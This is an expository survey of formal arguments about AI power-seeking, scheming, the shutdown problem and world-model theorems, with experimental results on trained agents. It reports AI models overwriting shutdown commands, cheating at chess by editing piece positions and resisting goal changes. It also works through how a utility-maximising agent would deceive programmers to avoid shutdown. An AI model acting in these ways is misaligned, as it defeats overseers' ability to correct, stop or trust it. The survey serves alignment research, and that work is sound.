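Turner and Tadepalli also considered Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects treasure from rooms full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards could send it anywhere else. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms might stay in the first because a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere. Swapping the two rewards would then make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are more retargetable, so the tendency to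 seek power would grow as AI improves.

This result assumes competence rather than optimality, and it probably covers most systems worth building, because people want AI they can direct to different tasks. But it is still a claim about most possible settings, and engineers choose which settings to use. Similarly, most positions of a steering wheel would take a car off the road, but drivers choose the ones that keep it on. The result is more worrying if engineers can't tell which settings are safe.

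Turner also came to doubt the step from rewards to goals. A footnote to the 2022 paper cites his argument that a capable trained network need not be optimising for reward. Reward changes the network's parameters during training, and what the network does in new situations depends on how those changes generalise. If so, knowing which behaviour is optimal for most reward functions doesn't tell us what goals a trained network will have. He later argued that the best-known counts of possible goals provide almost no evidence that current training methods will produce deceptive AI.

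### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to connect the theorems with training. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which may differ from the reward its designers used. They consider all the training-compatible goals, meaning those for which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal.

CoinRun, a simple video game, shows how such goals can differ. Researchers rewarded agents for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit this training perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, agents ignored it and ran to the end.

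Suppose our agent behaved well throughout training but never saw the fork or any of the four endings. Its training rewards then don't constrain how it values the endings, so we can rearrange those values and the resulting goal will still fit the training. By the same swapping argument, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, where *n* is the number of places it could go and return to indefinitely. With three such places, the fraction is at least 3/4, as before.

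Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like to see relaxed. For example, the agent must be far-sighted and unable to return from the fork to any state it met in training. The most important assumption here is that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. Under this assumption, an agent that had accepted shutdown in a thousand earlier tests would be no more likely to accept it at the fork. That is hard to believe, because networks usually carry over something from familiar cases to new ones.

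CoinRun partly supports both sides. The agents learned the wrong goal, and their behaviour in training didn't reveal this. But the goal they learned was close to the right one, not a random draw from the goals compatible with their training. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed most of the problem, and an engineer can do that without a general theory of goals.

### What random desires favour

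Philosophers have asked whether instrumental convergence holds even if an AI's goals really are random. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent and assumes we know nothing about its desires. He treats the strength of its desire for each way the world could be as an independent draw, with the same average and no lean towards high or low values. He proves that, in a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, however complicated the decision.

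The fork is consistent with this because the agent there gets a second choice at the junction. If chance picked the workshop, the library or the garden instead, the value of going right would be the average of three random rewards. That average is as likely to be below the reward for shutdown as above it, so the share of goals for which the agent avoids shutdown would fall from 75% to 50%. The 75% figure therefore depends on how much control the agent will have later, as well as on its goals.

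Gallow finds three biases in random agents. They lean towards acts that leave less to chance, because an act with one certain result is more likely to be very good or very bad than an act that averages over many results. They also tend to keep their desires, at least in many simple cases, since an agent whose desires change may later choose something it doesn't want now. Finally, they lean towards options that leave them more choices later, as at the fork.

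The bias towards more choices can favour risking death over staying safe. Gallow's example is an agent that can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death, and faces the same choice again whenever it survives. Suppose there are at most five rounds and the agent is equally likely to pick any plan. It can plan to stop at any of the five rounds or never to stop, so five of its six plans begin with a game of Russian roulette.

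Gallow concludes that the thesis is "mostly false", because he finds no bias towards most of the items on Bostrom's list. He also thinks armchair arguments can't replace empirical work on which desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is open to dispute, since Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

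Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one option offers every lottery another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, as more money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

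Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such cases and still predict what random agents tend to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options:

- Shield: rule out one outcome of its choice and get each of the others with probability 1/3.
- Boost: raise one outcome of its choice to probability 1/2 and get each of the others with probability 1/6.

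An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, can get 1 from the shield but only 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, can get 1/3 from the shield and 1/2 from the boost. We can't say which option gives more power, or which an unknown agent would take, without knowing which kind of goal is more common.

This problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because nearly every goal would favour being able to bring about almost any outcome. If AI systems instead have many competitors, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little about them from instrumental convergence. He thinks the thesis contains "a non-trivial grain of truth", but adds that he hasn't given any reason to think the goals of actual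 AI systems will be anything like random.

### Counting schemers

A similar count appears in arguments that trained AI will scheme, which means pretending to share people's aims while planning to gain power. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, take their version from a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher. It goes roughly like this:

1. A schemer behaves well in training because this helps it gain power later. That strategy would serve almost any long-term goal, so a schemer could have a huge variety of goals.
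2. A system that isn't a schemer has to have benign motives, which is a much narrower requirement.
3. So many more schemers than non-schemers would do well in training.
4. So, unless we have some reason to expect otherwise, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Suppose a network has learned to label a set of handwritten digits correctly, and an engineer gives it 100 new ones. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new digits, all compatible with perfect performance on the old ones. If we weighted these labellings equally, as in the meal example, we would expect about ten correct labels, yet ordinary networks get nearly all 100 right.

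They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. They also doubt that an AI has basic goals separate from its behaviour. In their view, training shapes behaviour directly, and people then describe that behaviour in terms of goals.

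Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said he already considered experiments the most promising source of evidence about scheming. His report also includes a looser version of the argument: training could end in a schemer in many different ways, so we should take the possibility seriously. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely, but it gives no probability, and a critic can make an equally loose argument that networks won't generalise.

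Another reply was that networks generalise because people worked hard to find training methods that make them do so. On this view, it would have been reasonable to expect networks to fail to generalise before those methods were found, and nobody has yet found equivalent methods for preventing scheming. But this also supports the critics' main point, because the result depended on the methods people chose, and nobody could have predicted how well those methods would work by counting possible functions.

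One could also repair the argument by counting settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Training selects these settings, and many more of them may produce a simple function than a complicated one. Counting settings may therefore remove the prediction that networks never generalise, and would fit the evidence that networks favour simple patterns. The argument would then depend on whether schemers are simple. A schemer's goal might be very short to describe, but the system also has to work out when to pretend. Nobody knows how to count the settings that produce each kind of system.

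One weakness of the comparison with digits is that scheming is harder to detect than a failure to generalise. A network that fails to generalise gets new digits wrong, so an engineer finds out as soon as she tests it, but a good schemer would pass any test it recognised as a test. Success on new examples is therefore strong evidence against the counting argument about digits and much weaker evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope have removed a reason to expect scheming, but they haven't given us a reason to rule it out.

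A better case for scheming would explain why training favours it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) tries to do this. It argues that a capable system with the wrong goals will behave well as long as it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. The system will then earn high rewards, and training will reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour. The argument depends on the system having such goals before training can remove them, but it describes a process that researchers can look for signs of in real models.

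### Power-seeking in trained models

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for correct results makes it seek power. They compared copies of OLMo-3, an open language model, saved at different points in its training, and measured how often each one showed instrumental behaviour, such as self-preservation, acquiring resources, deception or resisting oversight.

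The rate was 25.0% before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards began. It rose to 46.1% at around step 200, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a version with 32 billion parameters, measured only before and after this training, the rate fell from 35.53% to 22.37%.

This directly tests the premise that the theorems leave out, though for only one family of models. It counts against the prediction that more training of this kind always produces more power-seeking. It also shows that an engineer could conclude little from a single measurement. An engineer who stopped at step 200 would have thought that training had nearly doubled the rate of power-seeking, but the finished model had less than half the original rate.

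In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) tested some of the most capable models in a more realistic setting. They gave each model the job of a system administrator on a simulated Linux computer, where it had chances to acquire resources, protect itself or hide what it was doing. After using human judgements to correct for errors in the automatic scoring, they estimated power-seeking rates of 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, their method detected the power-seeking every time.

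These rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that current models have random goals and pursue them competently, since extra resources and less oversight would help with most goals. They are weaker evidence against scheming. The check with explicit prompts shows that the method can detect requested power-seeking, but a model that recognised the test might have hidden its aims. Azarm and Wei also found that models resisted changes to their goals more often than they sought power, and keeping one's goals is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow considered most plausible.

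Other experiments have produced more dramatic behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes one in which models played chess against Stockfish, a strong chess program. The models occasionally cheated by editing the positions of the pieces, especially when the researchers told them they couldn't win by normal play. In another experiment, researchers asked models to solve maths problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to.

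The result of the shutdown experiment has at least two explanations, even though the experiment looks like the fork. A model may try to keep running because that would help it achieve whatever goal it has, as instrumental convergence predicts. Or it may have learned from training on maths problems to get past anything that stops it finishing them. An engineer would handle the two cases differently. In the second, she could reward models for stopping when told to, much as moving the coin fixed CoinRun.

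## Shutdown theorems and the premise they tell designers to drop

Later tests with the same maths problems favoured the second explanation. As Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, three of the most capable models in the original experiment had resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers said they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system, which should have increased the resistance if it came from a desire to survive.

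Clear instructions may be enough for these models, but a more capable agent could understand an instruction to stop and still have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Some researchers have therefore asked what preferences an agent would need for people to be able to shut it down.

### What is shutting down worth?

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called this the shutdown problem. They imagined an agent with a button for turning it off, and looked for a utility function that would make the agent:

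- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not try to prevent people from pressing it;
- not press it or get people to press it;
- make sure that any other agents it builds obey the button too;
- otherwise do its job as well as possible.

The obvious approach is to give the agent one utility for its work if nobody presses the button and another for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose its work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. It can deceive them, which cuts the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either takes some effort and lowers the value of its work to 9. Its expected utilities are then:

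| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Deceive the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

An agent that values shutting down too little deceives people to stay on, and one that values it too much may do something harmful on purpose so that people turn it off. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds for any action that gives up some utility and changes the chance that the shutdown button is pressed.

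The middle row works because shutting down is worth exactly as much as working. But the value of working changes, and an agent that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose from being off. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method of Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference, which keeps the two values equal. Let *U*ₙ be the utility of normal work and *U*ₛ the utility of shutting down properly. If someone presses the button, the agent gets

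*U*ₛ + E[*U*ₙ if unpressed] − E[*U*ₛ if pressed],

where E is the expected value after the agent's first action. On average the two *U*ₛ terms cancel, so the agent expects the same utility either way and won't pay anything to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, since nothing it does by then can alter the correction.

This fails in two ways. First, suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and adding code to stop the machines when someone presses the button would take slightly longer. Omitting this feature lowers *U*ₛ, but the correction rises to compensate, so the agent won't accept even the smallest delay to add it.

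In the other failure, the agent links the button to a chance event. Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[*U*ₙ if unpressed] is 10. The correction also gives the agent 10 on average after a press, so it builds the arm. A more powerful agent might arrange for people to shut it down whenever things go badly.

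Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception, since an agent that gains from deceiving people would look for forms of deception that the penalties don't cover. They thought it possible that no simple combination of the two utility functions would work, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, though they didn't know what could replace it. Their results rule out several specific designs but don't prove that every utility function fails.

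### Three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved theorems that cover more agents because they don't start from a utility function. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which others are available;
- its preferences are transitive;
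- it thinks at least one step ahead;
- if it prefers one thing to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the first;
- it doesn't mind if probability shifts between things it is indifferent between;
- it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press of the button if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects afterward.

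In the main step, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone or guard it. Both choices can lead to shutdown or to staying on, but the chance of shutdown is, say, 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it guards it. By the last two premises, guarding doesn't change how good either future is. Guarding therefore gives an agent that prefers to stay on a better chance of the future it prefers, so by the fourth premise it will guard the button.

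The last premise also deals with Shah's twitching robot. His construction could equally produce an agent that values leaving buttons alone for its own sake, and the theorem wouldn't apply to that agent. As with the bacterium, the result gets its content from a premise about what the agent cares about and doesn't depend on how the agent works inside.

An agent could avoid the first theorem's conclusion by having no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows that this is unlikely for a useful agent with complete preferences, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. Its run may be short or long, and it may discover from 0 to 5 facts in either case. Between two runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts.

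Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, so it must also prefer the long run with 3 to the short run with 3. By the same reasoning, for each short run, there is at most one long run that the agent finds equally good. There are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

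Guarding a button takes time, which might deter the agent. The third theorem is about how much the agent would give up to stay on. Suppose it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. Also suppose it doesn't mind whether it shuts down right after finding 50 facts or first spends a day finding nothing. It must then prefer finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down, so it would sacrifice today's 50 facts to stay on. More patient agents would sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

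### Which premise could go?

An agent that never tampers with its button must break at least one premise of these theorems. Thornley therefore went through the premises and asked, for each, whether engineers could train a useful agent that breaks it and whether that would help. These were the main candidates:

| Premise to drop | What the agent would be like | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking a step ahead | Ignores what it will do next | Probably useless |
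| Preferring better chances | Doesn't try to make good results likelier | Barely sensible when anything is uncertain |
| Not caring about tampering | Dislikes interfering with the button | Nobody can check that the dislike is broad and strong enough |
| Patience | Cares little about later results | Less useful the less patient it is |
| Ignoring other available options | Could use Armstrong's correction | The failures on the building site and with the coin |
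| Completeness | Can't rank some pairs of options | Needed further study |

Most engineers would probably first try training an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. If they reward it for not blocking a person's way to the button, it might learn to avoid only that trick, and later use a misleading argument, a decoy button or a copy of itself that has no button. Even an agent that learned to dislike tampering in general might still do it if it saw a chance to achieve far more than it could in training.

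Thorstad thinks this option deserves more credit. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working but also care about obeying a request to stop. It might even take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and so want to shut down. Thorstad concludes that the first theorem doesn't show that shutdown would be difficult in a catastrophe unless we also assume that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

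This is a fair criticism of the theorem as an argument for catastrophe, but it does less damage to the theorem's use in design. An engineer still has to make sure the agent cares about requests, and Soares and colleagues described how an agent that learns from people can fail to. If programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it may try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

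A designer can also give up part of the specification. Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging people to stop it before a disaster. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down, and argue that they can prevent it from manipulating people into shutting it down. The theorems are compatible with all of these choices, so an engineer needs other reasons to pick one.

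### Preferences with gaps

Thornley chose to drop completeness, which lets an agent have preferential gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Unlike indifference, a gap can persist when one option improves slightly. If Maria is indifferent between two identical cups of tea, adding a penny to one will make her prefer it. If she can't choose between becoming a nurse and becoming a pilot, adding a penny to the pilot's salary won't settle her choice.

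He proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would prefer 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long, but would have no preference between any short run and any long run. All 36 pairs become gaps. The argument that allowed only six no longer works, because it depended on treating every lack of preference as indifference.

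This describes choices between certain outcomes, but in practice an agent rarely knows how long it will run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule Thornley derived for uncertain cases, using some further conditions. If two options leave the same lengths possible, the agent works out each option's expected utility given each length, adds these up for each option, and picks the option with the larger total. It ignores how likely each length is.

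Suppose the agent's owners will shut it down after either one hour or two. If it keeps working, it will have 10 facts after one hour or 20 after two, and the chance of early shutdown is 50%. If it spends some of its time guarding the shutdown button, it will have 8 or 18 facts, but the chance of early shutdown falls to 1%. An ordinary maximiser compares 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 with 0.01 × 8 + 0.99 × 18 = 17.9, and guards the button. Thornley's agent adds the outcomes without weighting them by probability, so it compares 10 + 20 = 30 with 8 + 18 = 26, and keeps working.

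The agent behaves roughly as a person might if she were certain that nothing could change the time of her death. It can still plan for a long run, because it counts the facts it would find in one. But under the rule, the agent decides against guarding against shutdown only because guarding takes resources. If a way of resisting shutdown took none, or also helped with the agent's work, the rule would give no protection.

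*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person. Its "non-Archimedean" utilities also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

### Would a capable agent keep its gaps?

The money pump suggests an objection. Suppose an agent has a gap between an apple and a banana, meaning it prefers neither, and adding a cent to either one doesn't change that. It could swap its apple for a banana, then swap the banana and a cent for an apple, ending up a cent poorer. If agents with gaps are bound to lose money like this, a capable agent might get rid of its gaps.

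The agent can keep the gap and still avoid the loss by remembering which options it has turned down. If it refuses anything worse than one of those options, it won't pay a cent to get its apple back.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky's introduction to the subject, refers to a "large family of coherence theorems". People often took such theorems to show that an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximiser or risk choosing a strategy worse than another available to it. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley replied that no theorem shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, assumes that the agent has complete preferences, so it can't show what happens to an agent with incomplete ones.

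*There are no coherence theorems* annoyed some readers. One commenter called the title plainly wrong because the theorems exist, and thought Thornley needed a better argument against completeness. Another wrote that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky's looser version is that if an agent avoids some way of defeating itself, we can view it as having a corresponding kind of coherence.

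Neither reply supplies the theorem that Thornley says is missing, though his title may be provocative. The missing theorem is what matters to a designer, because a proof that agents that avoid losses must have complete preferences would rule out his proposal.

Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, proved a result for a world without chance, where an agent's values concern only the state at a fixed final time. All runs in that world have the same length, but Thornley's agent has gaps in its preferences only between runs of different lengths, so the result doesn't seem to threaten it.

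Yudkowsky's later point about training is a bigger problem for Thornley's proposal. If training rewards facts, an agent that tosses a coin between a short run with no facts and a long run with five will score badly. Ordinary training would therefore tend to remove the preference gaps that Thornley wants, whether or not any theorem rules them out. To keep them, engineers would need a reward that favours them.

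### Rewarding variety

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed one in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. They therefore aim for an agent that randomly picks how long to run and then does as well as possible for that length.

They tested the idea in gridworlds, small grids of squares that an agent moves around to collect coins. In their main example, a run ends after 4 moves, but stepping on a certain square delays the end by 4 more moves. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent with the usual reward, equal to the value of the coins it collects, therefore has an incentive to delay the end.

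The new reward depends on what the agent did before. Researchers run the agent through the same gridworld many times in a row. On run number *i*, collecting a coin worth *c* earns

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and *λ* is 0.9. Dividing by *m* makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same before the discount.

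Suppose the agent has delayed the end in each of its first ten runs. In the eleventh, a perfect long run earns 0.9^(10 − 5), or about 0.59, and a perfect short run earns 0.9^(0 − 5), or about 1.69. The agent does better if it varies the length. Because the researchers prevent it from remembering earlier runs, it can't alternate and can vary the length only by choosing at random.

They proved that any policy that maximises this reward over two or more runs scores as high as possible on two measures:

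- Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose.
- Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

The first agents used a table of numbers instead of a neural network. They trained for 131,072 runs, in series of 64, and learned to be both useful and neutral. They didn't need many more runs than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins well. But each agent trained in a single gridworld, so it could have memorised what to do there.

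Cullen and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks in 976 gridworlds, including rotated and reflected copies, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. They tested the agents in 200 other gridworlds based on designs the agents had never seen. They also fine-tuned a language model on 400 written descriptions of similar choices, each with five possible plans.

| System | Usefulness | Neutrality |
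|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

In a gridworld with two lengths, a neutrality of 0.75 would mean choosing one length about 79% of the time, so the networks were still some way from indifference. Surprisingly, they were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful in the new gridworlds than networks trained with the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the more useful networks from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

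A more relevant test is whether a system will pay to change when it shuts down. A later post, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes this test on two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using choices that differed from those in training. It reports that the training cut Qwen's average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts for each model. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice on 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama.

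The change is large and in the right direction, but Thornley wants agents that never resist shutdown. A model with a 30% chance of interfering at each of five independent opportunities has an 83% chance of interfering at least once. The tests are also multiple-choice questions about imaginary gridworlds, and a model can answer them without having any stable attitude to its own shutdown.

Thorstad objects that the agent would achieve much less even if the design succeeded. Suppose a short run collects 1 coin and a long run collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always collects 100, yet both get the top score for usefulness. Adding coins to the long run can increase the loss without limit.

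Cullen and colleagues accept that expected coins would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness, but they avoid that measure because it rewards an agent for preferring longer runs. In uncertain cases, Thornley's agent wouldn't choose at random, and it would still use its time well however long it ran. But it would also refuse to give anything up for a longer run, even when its owners wanted one. If breaking down counts as shutting down, a delivery robot might not spend time avoiding potholes.

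### What the training method had to supply

Engineers don't need assumptions about training to work out which premises of Thornley's theorems they could drop, or to derive how an agent with the right preferential gaps would treat uncertainty about trajectory lengths. They need such assumptions only when they try to produce the agent.

Designers need a training method that can learn to choose at random. Standard methods that estimate the value of each action and take the best one can't do this, so Thornley and colleagues used one that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. They also had to put the agent in situations it couldn't tell apart and stop it from remembering its earlier choices. Finally, they needed at least a rough figure for the most the agent could achieve in a run of each length, which is easy to calculate for coins on a small grid but could be very hard for an open-ended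 task.

The training method also affected the results in other work on shutdown. In an earlier experiment that Thornley and colleagues describe, researchers trained agents in a gridworld where an interruption sometimes stopped them. Agents trained with Rainbow, which estimates the values of actions, allowed the interruption, while agents trained with A2C learned to avoid it. An engineer who knew only that an agent was a neural network couldn't have predicted whether it would allow the interruption.

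The agents' architecture mattered much less. The same reward made agents more neutral whether they were tables of numbers, simple networks or transformers, although the researchers had to change the training algorithm for each one.

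## The theorem that general agents contain world models

Thornley's theorems start from an agent's preferences, but other results use only how well a system does its job to draw conclusions about what information it must contain. The best-known early one is the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970, and their paper's title states the claim: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

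If they were right, an engineer could learn a lot about how a system works inside just from knowing that it succeeds. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

### A regulator that ignores the weather

Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a controller sees whether the weather is sunny or cloudy and sets the blinds in a greenhouse. If it shuts them in sunshine and opens them under cloud, the greenhouse stays at the same mild temperature every day, so the controller is as successful as possible.

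They proved that such a regulator, if it has no needless complications, always responds to the same situation in the same way. The controller's rule therefore assigns one position of the blinds to each kind of weather, and they called such an assignment a model.

Now suppose the greenhouse also has a heater strong enough to make it hot in any weather. A controller that always leaves the heater on also produces the same temperature every day, without measuring the weather. By Conant and Ashby's definitions, it is a good regulator and its rule is a model of the weather, even though it overheats the plants and does the same thing in sun and cloud.

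Wentworth complained in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the theorem's original paper might have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he had come across. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly concludes that the main theorem is correct but trivial.

Wentworth's repair requires the controller to prepare for many possible tasks. Suppose it reads its instruments in the morning, stores a note, and finds out only in the evening which task it has to do. It then has only the note and the evening's instructions to work from. If any difference in what the readings imply about the greenhouse would change the best way to do at least one task, an optimal controller's note must contain everything the readings imply about the greenhouse. A note that contains exactly this information can reasonably be called a model of the greenhouse. *A Generalization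 of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the 1970 result to noisy systems, but a regulator is forced to keep information about the system by the variety of tasks, not by the noise.

### Goals of depth *n*

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that also depends on variety. It applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. In each state the agent has at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.

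The agent's goals specify states to reach and actions to take. A simple goal might be to reach the kitchen eventually, or to have a door open at the next step. Longer goals put several simple goals in order, and the number of these sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

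The competence premise is that the agent has a failure rate of at most *δ*, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any policy could have. If the best possible robot would deal with the broken machine 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time. The agent needn't satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the theorem assumes nothing about its architecture or training.

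From this premise, Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability *P* in the environment. The error in each estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Suppose a door opens half the time when the robot pushes it, and *δ* is 0. At depth 51 the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimated probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At depth 5,001 the error is at most √(0.5/5,000) = 0.01. Reducing the maximum error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times the depth.

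A high failure rate loosens the bound only modestly. If an agent achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate (*δ* = 0.75), the bound is twice as large as for an optimal agent. Goals about four times as deep would make up for that.

The bound is much less useful for rare events, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about rare accidents. If pushing the door sets off an alarm 1% of the time, the error at depth 51 could be about 0.02, twice the probability of the alarm, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent knows the alarm can go off.

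### Reading a probability from first moves

The proof is also a method for extracting the estimates. It gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the robot starts between a red button and a green one, and the door swings shut after each attempt. The robot succeeds if it does either of these:

- press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times;
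- press the green button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

The first move commits the robot to one side, so a competent robot presses the button for the likelier result. If the door opens with probability 0.3, the chances are:

| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
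| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

With ten pushes, a perfect robot switches from the green button to the red one when *k* reaches 3. An observer who doesn't know the probability can find the switch by trying each *k* and watching which button the robot presses, then estimate the probability as (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With a hundred pushes, the robot switches at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. Each push takes two sub-goals and pressing the button takes one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

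A higher failure rate makes the estimate less precise. If *δ* is 0.5, the robot may back the less likely side whenever that side is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, which would give an estimate of 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35.

Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a model of the whole environment. The observer doesn't need the robot's code, so the method could work on a system whose developer keeps its parameters private. The agent also doesn't have to be competent at every goal, because the proof uses only a small set of these either-or goals.

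This reverses the problem of Sam's smoking, where the observer tried to work out what Sam wanted. The observer now sets the goal, assumes the agent is good at achieving it, and works out what the environment is like. The competence premise also rules out the explanations that caused trouble in Sam's case, since a robot that did the opposite of what its goal required would fail. Shah's twitching robot also maximises a utility function, but it doesn't meet the premise because it can't get to the kitchen when asked.

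### A test on twenty states

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. For each amount of training they used ten agents, each with different experience. These are some of the average errors in the extracted probabilities:

| Steps of training | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
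|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

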